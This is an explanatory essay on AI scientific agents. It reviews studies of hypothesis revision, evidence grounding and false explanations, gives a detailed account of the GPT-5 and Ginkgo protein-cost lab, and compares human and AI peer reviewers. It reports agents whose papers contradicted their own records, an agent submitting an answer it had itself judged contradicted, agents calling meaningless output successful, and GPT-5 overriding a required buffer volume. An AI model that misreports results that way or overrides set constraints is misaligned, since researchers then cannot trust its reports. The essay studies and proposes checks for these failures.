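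Language models can propose explanations from outside a fixed list, as one did when it identified quartz in the ancient pigments. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an agent that does this more systematically. It keeps several models of what causes what, compares their predictions with the results of its experiments, and rewrites the models that fail. The agent explained and predicted results more accurately than the agents its developers compared it with.

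An agent still has to test a new hypothesis on new data. If it sees 50 successes in 100 trials and then proposes a rate of 0.5, those trials can't count as independent support, because the agent chose the rate to fit them. With enough freedom to revise its hypotheses, it could invent a cause for every unlucky batch of trials. *EvoSCM* first checks a revised model against the old evidence and then uses it to plan further experiments, which can reveal that an explanation fits only the earlier data.

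Filbry and colleagues also tested whether language models can update probabilities correctly. In one game, a model received measurements of an invented protein and assigned probabilities to a list of possible classes. The researchers compared its answers with the probabilities Bayes' rule required. Models that answered directly generally violated the rule. Recent reasoning models followed it exactly in the simpler cases, and came close in the hard ones when they could also write and run code. That removes one objection to putting language models in charge of experiments. But the protein's true class was always on the list, so the game didn't test whether a model would notice that the right answer was missing. The researchers also used the game Twenty Questions, in which the model keeps its own changing list of animals. This is closer to real research, but nobody can calculate one exact set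 of probabilities to check the model's answers against.

### Do agents revise their views?

The most detailed study of this question is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García et al., 2026), which covers more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks mostly required carrying out a procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, or to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. All three are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

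The researchers examined the reasoning in just over 600 of these runs using traces, the written records of what an agent thought, did and observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the parts of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. It then linked related parts, for example a piece of evidence and a hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. It recorded that the agent had ignored evidence if a result had no link to any later judgement or hypothesis. It recorded a revision if evidence against one hypothesis led the agent to adopt another.

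By these definitions, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against it is clear (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*).

The percentages are easy to misread. Agents did not revise their beliefs after only 26% of refutations. The 26% is the share of all traces that contained at least one revision, and the other 74% include traces in which no result contradicted the agent. The figures for each model are more informative:

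| Model | Traces with an unused result | Traces with a revision after refutation | Traces with a contradiction left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 8% |

Some of Claude's traces may have contained both a revision and an unresolved contradiction, so at most 64% contained either. Claude therefore revised at least once in nearly two-thirds or more of the traces in that group. That rate is still a serious problem for an unsupervised scientist, but it is much better than 26%. None of these figures is very secure, because a passage in the same appendix gives revision rates of only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o.

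The 68% probably overstates the problem too. Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files. If an agent left one result in 18 unused, 68% of its traces with 20 results would contain at least one unused result. Claude was also instructed to omit a link if it was uncertain, and a missing link made a result look ignored. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but they were judging annotations Claude had already made, and they seldom objected to the same ones.

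Some cases are hard to excuse. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a molecule whose simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed only three. It wrote that the measured molecule therefore couldn't be the one it had proposed, but then submitted its proposal as the final answer on the grounds that simulations can contain errors. In another, it asked for a list of possible structures, received 20 that included the right one, and went on guessing without using the list.

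Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps helped with procedural tasks, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that developers will need to train the models themselves to reason better, because changing the software around a model had little effect on performance.

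*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) is more optimistic about the surrounding software. In its tests, an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on testing and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. When a protocol required the agent to record each belief and tie every change to evidence, the agent went through the full cycle, including belief updates. The record makes the agent's reasoning easier to audit, but an agent could fill it in correctly without it affecting the next experiment.

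### Can a trace show what an agent believes?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that a model's reasoning text is very informative. Science News quotes an analogy in which a fitness trainer tells someone over the phone to do ten crunches. The person could make the right noises and claim to have finished without doing any. Similarly, models can write plausible reasoning that plays no part in producing the answer. Kambhampati and others have found that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still get right answers.

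This objection weakens the case both for and against the agents. An agent may use a result without mentioning it, so the trace makes it look less responsive to evidence than it was. It may also write that it has revised a hypothesis when the revision has no effect on what it does next.

Zhang and Li (2026) argue in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that a single run can't establish whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence. Two agents could produce the same trace and the same correct answer, even if only one of them would have changed its answer if the data had supported a different one. An evaluator who sees only those runs has to give both agents the same score. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change the data and run them again.

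Zhang and Li did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they edited the data files to make three more versions. One kept the evidence intact but shuffled its order, one removed the evidence for the right answer, and one made the data support a different answer. They counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also changed or qualified it when they removed the evidence, and switched to the new answer when the data supported it.

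| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, these models are much newer than those in the trace study. All five could answer most of the questions before they saw any data. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of cell lining blood vessels. The researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data, but the agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway.

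A scientist might also keep an old answer if the new data contradicted well-established biology. An agent that was 99% sure of PECAM1 would still be 83% sure after seeing data 20 times more likely under a rival answer. But this is a weaker justification for the agents here, because they didn't mention a conflict in most runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal. They were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, and followed 67% of those.

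The models' prior knowledge does seem to be the main cause. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but often didn't rely on them when they recognised the genes. That fits the dye experiment, in which Claude Opus 5 didn't know it was mixing colours and had to learn from the readings. It also suggests that hiding the names of the chemicals or genes from the agent that interprets the results would be an easy precaution.

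The test used multiple-choice questions about existing data, and agents could sometimes answer by ruling out the other options. An agent that runs its own experiments could collect more evidence when something looked wrong, but we don't know from this test whether it would.

### Newer models on open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, chose 15 of their own papers and proposed an unpublished follow-up to each that required only computer experiments. Nine agents each tried to carry out every project and write a paper about it, with no time limit. In 85 of the 135 papers, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records.

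The rate fell from 14 papers out of 15 for Claude Opus 5 to 5 out of 15 for the later Claude Opus 5.5. It was 3 for GPT-5.6-Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so it may have missed faults in its own work. Still, the improvement within the Claude family suggests that agents are getting better at reporting what they found. None of the papers met every requirement the scientists had set.

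Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the traces themselves. In 58, the agent accepted weak checks of its own work or overlooked evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognised a shortfall but reported it or carried on instead of trying to fix it. Reporting a shortfall is at least honest, and a person short of time might do the same.

One of the weak checks failed because it relied on an incomplete list. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out four of the planned runs. It then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished. That program checked against the launcher's list, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete. An agent that tests only the hypotheses on its list can similarly miss the truth if the correct hypothesis isn't listed.

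Agents can also fail to question a result that is too good to be true. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research projects by agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, three of which failed. The agents described meaningless output, such as an average error of exactly zero, as a successful test of the hypothesis. In the fourth project, early experiments showed that a method for detecting attempts to misuse a chatbot didn't work, so the agents changed course and investigated why. A conference accepted the resulting paper, though people had chosen the idea and toned down some of the paper's claims.

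### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent can also find a measurement that works and give a false explanation of why it works. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested this with a simulated detector in ice that records flashes of light from passing particles. Agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons.

Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. In four of the Claude episodes and three of the Gemini ones, the agent's result held up on its own data but its explanation didn't. The abstract of *Position* on the conference's website reports four Gemini cases. The extra case may be an episode whose result was no better than chance, which the full paper classifies as an ordinary failure.

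Three of the Claude agents found a measurement that worked but gave the same wrong explanation for it. They used the share of photons (particles of light) that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At a distance of 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated the two well. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. But when Eulig counted the photons that arrived within one nanosecond of the first, the share was 17% for electrons and 37% for muons, the opposite of what the explanation implies.

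The first measurement worked because an electron event contained about eight times as many photons as an event from the other kind of particle. With so many photons, a few usually arrived very late and lengthened the event, so most of the others fell within its first quarter. At 25 metres, both kinds of particle produced only about four photons per event, and the share that fell within the first quarter was 51% for both. An agent that relied on its explanation would have expected the measurement to keep working at 25 metres.

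A fourth agent tested a false statement about electrons in Eulig's instructions and rejected it. But it then defended its preferred measurement by saying that the muons' arrival times should spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own data showed a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds.

Eulig proposes a check that a program could run before anyone accepts an explanation:

1. Take the agent's explanation of why its method works.
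2. Work out what it predicts under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it.
3. Run the experiment there, or look up the result if it already exists.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person.

This exposed four of the seven false explanations. To catch the other three, Eulig had to calculate a better measurement that was already known, which wouldn't be possible on a new problem. Eulig also designed the checks after seeing the failures, so we don't know how many new failures they would catch. An explanation that passes the checks may still be wrong under conditions nobody tried.

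The study is small, uses one simulator, and depends on one person's classification of the episodes, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The check is an experiment, and it would have been easy to design for the false theory that an amine catalysed the Suzuki reaction, because the theory predicted that a purer amine would work at least as well.

### A test for both failures

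Researchers could test whether physical feedback can correct these errors by running investigations in which they secretly control the cause of the result. Suppose an agent with a robotic laboratory must explain why a reaction sometimes gives a high yield. It starts with five possible explanations, and every bottle carries a code instead of a name. In some investigations, one of the five explanations is right. In others, the cause is a trace of metal that the researchers added to a solvent. In a third group, the cause is one of the five, but the researchers change it halfway through by swapping a bottle.

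The agent would have to state its explanation and predict the yield under conditions it hadn't tried. Experienced chemists would do the same investigations with the same equipment. In another version, a separate AI system would suggest further explanations and experiments to the agent.

The swapped bottle would test whether the agent revises its view, and the added metal would test whether it can consider explanations that aren't on its list. The investigations with a correct explanation on the list are also needed, because without them an agent that always blamed an unknown contaminant would appear to perform well. If agents working alone matched the chemists on all three, that would be good evidence that a loop can find its own mistakes, at least in this kind of chemistry. If they found the added metal only when the second system suggested new explanations, laboratories would need an independent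 critic, though not necessarily a human one.

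## How much correction people still supplied in the GPT-5 protein experiment

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston and had it look for a cheaper way to make a protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that within six months GPT-5 had brought the cost 40% below the best published figure. They call the laboratory autonomous, but they describe much of what people did during the campaign, so we can see which errors the experiments exposed, who noticed them and who corrected them.

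### The protein, the plates and the score

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Biologists break open bacteria and collect the liquid, called cell extract, that contains their protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, amino acids to build it from, a source of energy, salts, and a buffer to control acidity. These ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to predict which mixture will work best.

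The protein in this experiment glows green, which makes it easy to measure. After each reaction, an instrument shone light on the mixture and recorded the brightness of the glow. Every plate also held known amounts of the purified protein, and software used these to convert brightness into yield, in grams of protein per litre. The score was

cost per gram = cost of the mixture per litre / yield in grams per litre

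GPT-5 designed one plate of 384 small wells at a time, usually with 78 recipes in four wells each. The remaining wells held the purified protein and the controls. A validation program checked that the robots could carry out the design. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually kept them at 30 °C for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed more plates.

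The cheapest recipe from the GPT-5 experiment made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with the previous record of $698 for a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The new recipe also yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39.

The campaign had six rounds, which Smith and colleagues number from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed |
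|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Altered ingredient stocks that the robots dispensed unevenly |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, Jewett's paper and more data |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Began scoring GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that experts had written |

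Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes on 480 plates for the six rounds, although their counts for each round add up to only 28,008 recipes. For the whole project they report about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, and they don't explain what the other 100 or so plates were for. OpenAI gives these larger totals for the six rounds. The discrepancy doesn't affect the cost of the best recipe. The figures below on faulty plates refer to the 480 plates.

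### Who fixed the noisy readings

In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 criticised the variation in yield between wells with the same recipe, where the standard deviation was more than 40% of the average. Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredient stocks by hand to see which formed solid particles and which the robots dispensed inaccurately. They diluted three stocks so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, in larger volumes. They also replaced a starchy ingredient with a version made of shorter molecules, and made the solution of one amino acid more alkaline to keep it dissolved. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%.

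Without the repair, the laboratory would have needed about 22 wells instead of four to measure each recipe as precisely (a factor of (40/17)², or about 5.5).

Because the replicates disagreed, GPT-5 could tell that something was wrong, but not that an amino acid was coming out of solution. It also couldn't investigate, since it could only combine ingredients from a list. So we don't know whether it could have diagnosed the fault if it had been able to order tests of the stocks. A newer model might do better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data and describes how GPT-6 Astra improves on an earlier model and where it is still weak.

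Differences in incubation were another source of error. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and others went into a different incubator for six hours, with shaking. All four copies of a recipe were normally on the same plate, so their yields could agree closely even if the plate had spent ten extra hours in the incubator. GPT-5 did not receive the actual incubation times or the yields of the controls until people decided to supply them in the fourth round. Before then, it could easily have mistaken the effect of a longer incubation for the effect of a recipe.

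### Better materials and a rival's paper

GPT-5's notes included requests for so many new ingredients that the staff had the model rank them. The staff then bought the ones that were commercially available, which excluded most of the enzymes. Several of the purchased ingredients ended up in the best recipes.

One of GPT-5's requests is good evidence that it knew some useful biochemistry. It proposed replacing the usual building blocks of RNA, which were a large part of the cost, with a cheaper form that cells convert into the usual one. It had not yet seen Jewett's paper, whose recipe makes the same substitution, although it may have learned the idea from older papers during training. But all six of its best recipes contain nicotinamide, which is in Jewett's recipe and was not on GPT-5's list of priorities.

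The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, quotes Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty, who said the team then "took the gloves off". It gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer with data analysis software, Jewett's paper and more detailed results. It had also changed the DNA and improved the preparation of the cell extract. Because the team made these changes together, nobody can say how much, if at all, each one lowered the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* makes the same criticism.

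The comparison with Jewett's recipe has a similar problem. Smith and colleagues took its yield from Jewett's paper and don't report running the recipe with their own DNA and extract. They also priced the DNA and extract at the rates Jewett's group had used. Using the same prices makes the costs easier to compare, but if Ginkgo's extract worked better than Jewett's, the improvement would be attributed to GPT-5's recipe. In the cloning experiment, by contrast, the researchers ran the standard method alongside GPT-5's each time.

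According to the published figures, Jewett's mixture cost $1,676 per litre, and GPT-5's cheapest one cost about $1,283. Cheaper chemicals account for roughly $64 of the $393 difference. The rest came from using less extract (25% of the mixture instead of 30%) and about 40% less DNA. The robots added the same amounts of extract and DNA to every well by default, so people seem to have chosen these amounts. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, because its recipes gave high yields with less of both, but nobody has measured how much Jewett's recipe would yield with the smaller amounts.

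### The two faulty plates

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the mixture above the permitted total of 20 microlitres. They report finding both flaws after the robots had run the plates, and they changed the validation program to prevent the buffer flaw from recurring.

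Scientific American gives a somewhat different account of what appears to be the same error. Joy Jiao of OpenAI said that GPT-5 had included so many ingredients that it set the amount of water below zero. According to the magazine, technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume. On this account, a person found the error in the design before there were any results.

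The error might never have shown up in the results. If the wells had held 22 microlitres instead of 20, for example, every ingredient would have been about 9% more dilute than intended. A change in yield of that size would be hard to notice, because yields from identical wells typically vary by 17%. A program that adds up the volumes would catch the error every time.

The other faulty plate was much easier to spot. GPT-5 had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. The wells contained only two sugars, and none produced any protein. An agent that looked at the readings should have suspected the plate rather than concluded that all its recipes were bad. Smith and colleagues don't say who traced the failure to the code.

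Two faults in 480 plates is a low rate, but it applies to GPT-5 and the validation program together. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some failed validation. The rate also excludes flaws that nobody noticed.

### An AI grader that did not clearly help

In the first three rounds, another language model played the role of a senior scientist. It criticised each plate design and GPT-5's reasons for it, and the researchers used its scores to choose which designs to run. In the fourth and fifth rounds, the researchers chose at random among the valid designs.

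The grader's scores had no clear connection with success. The best recipes came from plates with both high and low scores, and the cost kept falling in the rounds without a grader. This is some reason to let the robots test a design rather than have a reviewer predict how well it will do, at least when testing is cheap.

These results aren't strong evidence that the grader was useless. If the researchers ran mostly high-scoring designs, they had few low-scoring ones for comparison. Each plate's score also covers 78 recipes, so it may not predict how well the best one performs. The first round without a grader also had better materials and Jewett's paper. A fair test would run equal numbers of high- and low-scoring plates in the same week. It could also have experienced biochemists score the same designs, since they might not predict the results any better than the grader.

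### From plates to tubes

The $422 figure came from tests that people ran by hand, not from the robots' 384-well plates. They retested promising recipes in 2-millilitre tubes, the kind that Jewett's laboratory had used. Yields were several times higher in the tubes than in the plates, and the recipes ranked in a different order. The letters in this table replace the long code numbers that Smith and colleagues use.

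| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 96-well plates (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewett's | $698 | 2.39 | not reported | about 0.25 |
| A | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

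Recipe A was the cheapest in tubes but had the lowest yield of the six in both kinds of plate. At these yields, it would cost about $4,400 per gram in the 384-well plates, compared with about $1,800 for recipe C. The likely reason is that the liquid got less oxygen in the plates. Liquid in the tubes has about five times as much surface area per unit of volume as liquid in the smallest wells, and the staff shook the tubes but left most of the 384-well plates still.

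The exact order is uncertain, because each yield is an average of only four or eight wells. Recipe E's yield of 0.78 in the small plates has a standard deviation of 0.58, which suggests some of its wells yielded far more than others. The three cheapest recipes in tubes are too close to rank. But the difference between A and C in the 96-well plates is much too large to be noise.

Choosing among these six recipes by the loop's own score would have ruled out the one that set the record. The plate measurements were correct for plates, but the hand tests gave people information about the recipes that the loop's main score could not. C or E would be better for a user with a robotic laboratory, while a user with shaken tubes could choose A, B or C.

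The recipes may also suit the green protein better than others. Smith and colleagues used recipe E to make 12 other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. That is a modest result for a general-purpose recipe, but they report no comparison with Jewett's older recipe on the same 12 proteins, so we don't know whether recipe E is worse.

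### Explanations that still need testing

After the last three rounds, GPT-5 also summarised what it had learned, with guidance from people. It concluded, for example, that the cheap ingredient spermidine raises yields, probably by stabilising RNA and the machinery that builds proteins. In the sixth round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre for recipes with spermidine and 0.131 for those without it. The researchers checked GPT-5's conclusions against their own calculations of median yields. They consider its explanations plausible but want further experiments.

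Their caution is sensible, because GPT-5 chose the ingredients of each recipe together and may have put spermidine mainly into recipes that were better in other ways. The two cheapest recipes in tubes contain no spermidine. Running each of 50 recipes with and without it would test the claim and fill less than two plates. The loop had the equipment for this test and lacked only a decision to run it instead of searching for another cheap recipe.

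### How the researchers and outsiders saw it

Smith and colleagues conclude that an autonomous laboratory can carry out a real scientific task, and expect such laboratories to take over more and more bench work within a few years. They describe human intervention as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of contributions includes more human work than that. Eight people prepared cell extract, four wrote the validation program and the code that linked it to the laboratory, two wrote the robots' protocols, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. All the authors have worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the study. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the work needed human oversight for protocol improvements and handling reagents, which fits the listed contributions better.

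Outside scientists gave mixed verdicts in February 2026. Buntz reports that Jewett told Nature GPT-5's recipe was "broadly similar" to the earlier one and that it was hard to know how much the published paper had helped. Jewett later told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". In Nature's *Automated robot scientists spark debate over the future of lab work*, the protein engineer Philip Romero predicts that such systems are "going to be the future of biology". Others in the article think the systems may not be useful for experiments without a clear measure of progress. A glowing protein provides such a measure, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

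### The interventions as review

Much of the human help consisted of supplying better materials, such as a purer ingredient, rather than reviewing the work. The table leaves out supplies and sorts the rest of what people did by the five jobs of human review.

| Job | What GPT-5 or other software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the design | The validation program rejected designs the robots could not run; an AI grader scored some of the rest | Wrote the validation rules and the robots' protocols; closed the loophole in the buffer rule |
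| Checking that the measurement is valid | GPT-5 noticed the variation between identical wells | Found and repaired the faulty stocks; retested recipes in tubes |
| Checking the inference | GPT-5 looked for patterns and proposed explanations | Recalculated the median yields; judged that the explanations needed more evidence |
| Judging novelty and importance | GPT-5 compared its results with published work | Chose the problem, the protein and the record to beat |
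| Deciding whether to do the work at all | No role reported | Approved the project; decided which ingredients to buy |

People made few corrections relative to the nearly 30,000 recipes GPT-5 designed, and nobody seems to have approved the recipes one by one. But a few of those corrections affected thousands of wells. Repairing the stocks probably mattered more than reviewing a thousand individual recipes would have.

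The first three jobs look fairly easy to automate further in this kind of experiment. A robot could check stocks for solid particles, and a program could schedule tests in tubes and matched comparisons. People kept the last two jobs by design. Shetty told Buntz that people are still good at choosing scientific questions. In WNYC's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, both Shetty and Kelly stress that people still need to supply the right questions.

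### Runs that would separate the contributions

The simplest and most useful missing experiment would be for Ginkgo to run Jewett's recipe and recipe A side by side in tubes, each once with the old DNA and extract and once with the new. If Jewett's recipe yielded 2.9 grams per litre with the new materials, instead of 2.39, its cost would fall to about $578 per gram and GPT-5's advantage would shrink from 40% to 27%. Also running Jewett's recipe with the smaller amounts of DNA and extract would show how much of that 27% came from the other ingredients.

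A larger experiment could measure what GPT-5 gained from Jewett's paper and from its new tools. GPT-5 would work with both, only the paper, only the tools, or neither, using the same materials each time. The 128 plates of the sixth round would allow 32 for each version. These plates would be better divided into several short, separate campaigns, because one lucky early recipe can influence everything that follows. Some campaigns should give GPT-5 shuffled results, as Gupta and colleagues did with genes, to test whether it was learning from the readings. Others should use Bayesian optimisation instead of GPT-5, to test whether a language model was necessary.

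To measure human correction, the researchers could plant a fault like the one in the first round, such as a stock that slowly forms solid particles. One group of agents would be able to order tests of the stocks and change them, a second would only be able to write notes about the problem, as GPT-5 did, and a third would have help from Ginkgo's staff. If the first group restored the precision of the readings as well as the third did, then better-equipped agents could have made the staff's repair themselves.

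None of this would show whether GPT-5 designs better experiments than people do. Jewett attributes OpenAI's advantage to its robots, which ran about 30,000 experiments, while Jewett's students ran 1,231 by hand. It is unclear which side would find the better recipe if both had robots.

Ginkgo has organised a contest to compare human scientists with OpenAI's agents. *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*, in The Information, reports that Kelly originally planned to have one leading scientist compete against OpenAI's latest models. 张, in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制*, reports that Ginkgo opened the contest to any scientist in September 2026, partly to avoid adding to researchers' anxiety about AI. Human teams and OpenAI's agents submit recipes for three proteins, beginning with the green one, and the same robots test them all. Both sides choose from the same list of chemicals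 and may add up to ten others. The later rounds also test qualities such as whether a protein has folded correctly, which a low cost per gram does not guarantee. The contest was due to run from mid-October to the end of the year. It should compare people and agents more fairly than the original experiment did. However, OpenAI's 2026 agents are much newer than GPT-5, so a win for them would not show how much of the earlier 40% was GPT-5's own work.

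## How well human review catches errors

People found faults in the GPT-5 experiment that the loop had not corrected, but that doesn't show how many faults people miss. To measure this, researchers plant errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report.

### What reviewers find when researchers plant errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. The researchers tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would help. Neither made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

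Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a larger trial at the BMJ. They sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups received training, which had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

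Reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Among those who did not reject, fewer than 40% noticed the error that reviewers caught most often, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. So although some reviewers may have found one fatal flaw and not listed the other eight, that can't fully explain the low scores.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would together find about 64% of the errors. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

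Reviewers can also miss basic problems. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a test in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that an invented manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

These tests are old, and they covered only people reading medical papers. A reader can't see that a dispenser clogged, while a chemist with the raw data and access to the stock bottles can investigate much more, as Ginkgo's staff did. The tests are therefore good evidence about journal review, but weaker evidence about what a scientist working beside the robots would catch.

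### AI reviewers on similar tests

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether language models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that every measure and exclusion had been reported, and no system flagged the omission. An autonomous laboratory that relied on such a reviewer might have similar trouble noticing that a necessary control was missing.

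Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also built a reviewer called Skepthical, which retrieves cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to test numbers. It found 71% of the astrophysics errors. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, at 81%. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Tools helped with some tasks, such as finding numerical errors in astrophysics, where Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% when it only read the papers and 91% when it could run programs.

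| Test | Reviewer | Errors planted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | Medical reviewers, on average | 8 in one paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | BMJ reviewers, on average | 9 major errors | 29% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, the best single system | 100 in ten papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 177 in 15 papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 180 in 15 papers | 81% |

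The table compares the best AI systems with average people, on different papers with different errors, so it does not show that AI reviewers are more than twice as good as people. The researchers also partly chose how hard the errors were. The models caught nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made them harder.

The AI reviewers also wrote far more. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. A reviewer who comments on everything will catch many errors, but somebody then has to work out which comments are right, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by having each system review clean copies of the papers. The false-alarm rate was below 10% for most systems, but they counted only clear claims of error, and AI models did much of the judging.

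### People and AI on the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took the journcals' own reviewer reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

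| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated person on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated person on each paper | 79% | 36% |

The best human reviewers made fewer false criticisms, but more of what the AI reviewers wrote was useful. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the highest-rated person is large enough to rule out chance with much confidence. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while people made about nine. This limit may have helped the AI reviewers by letting them leave out their weakest points, though Kim and colleagues consider it a handicap. The comparison may also understate what current AI reviewers can do, since all three models are now about a year old.

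Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46% of the points that people had raised. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no person had made, and 82% of those were correct. But the AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. About 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two people. This overlap is a reason not to replace three people with three AI systems, though replacing one of the three looks much safer.

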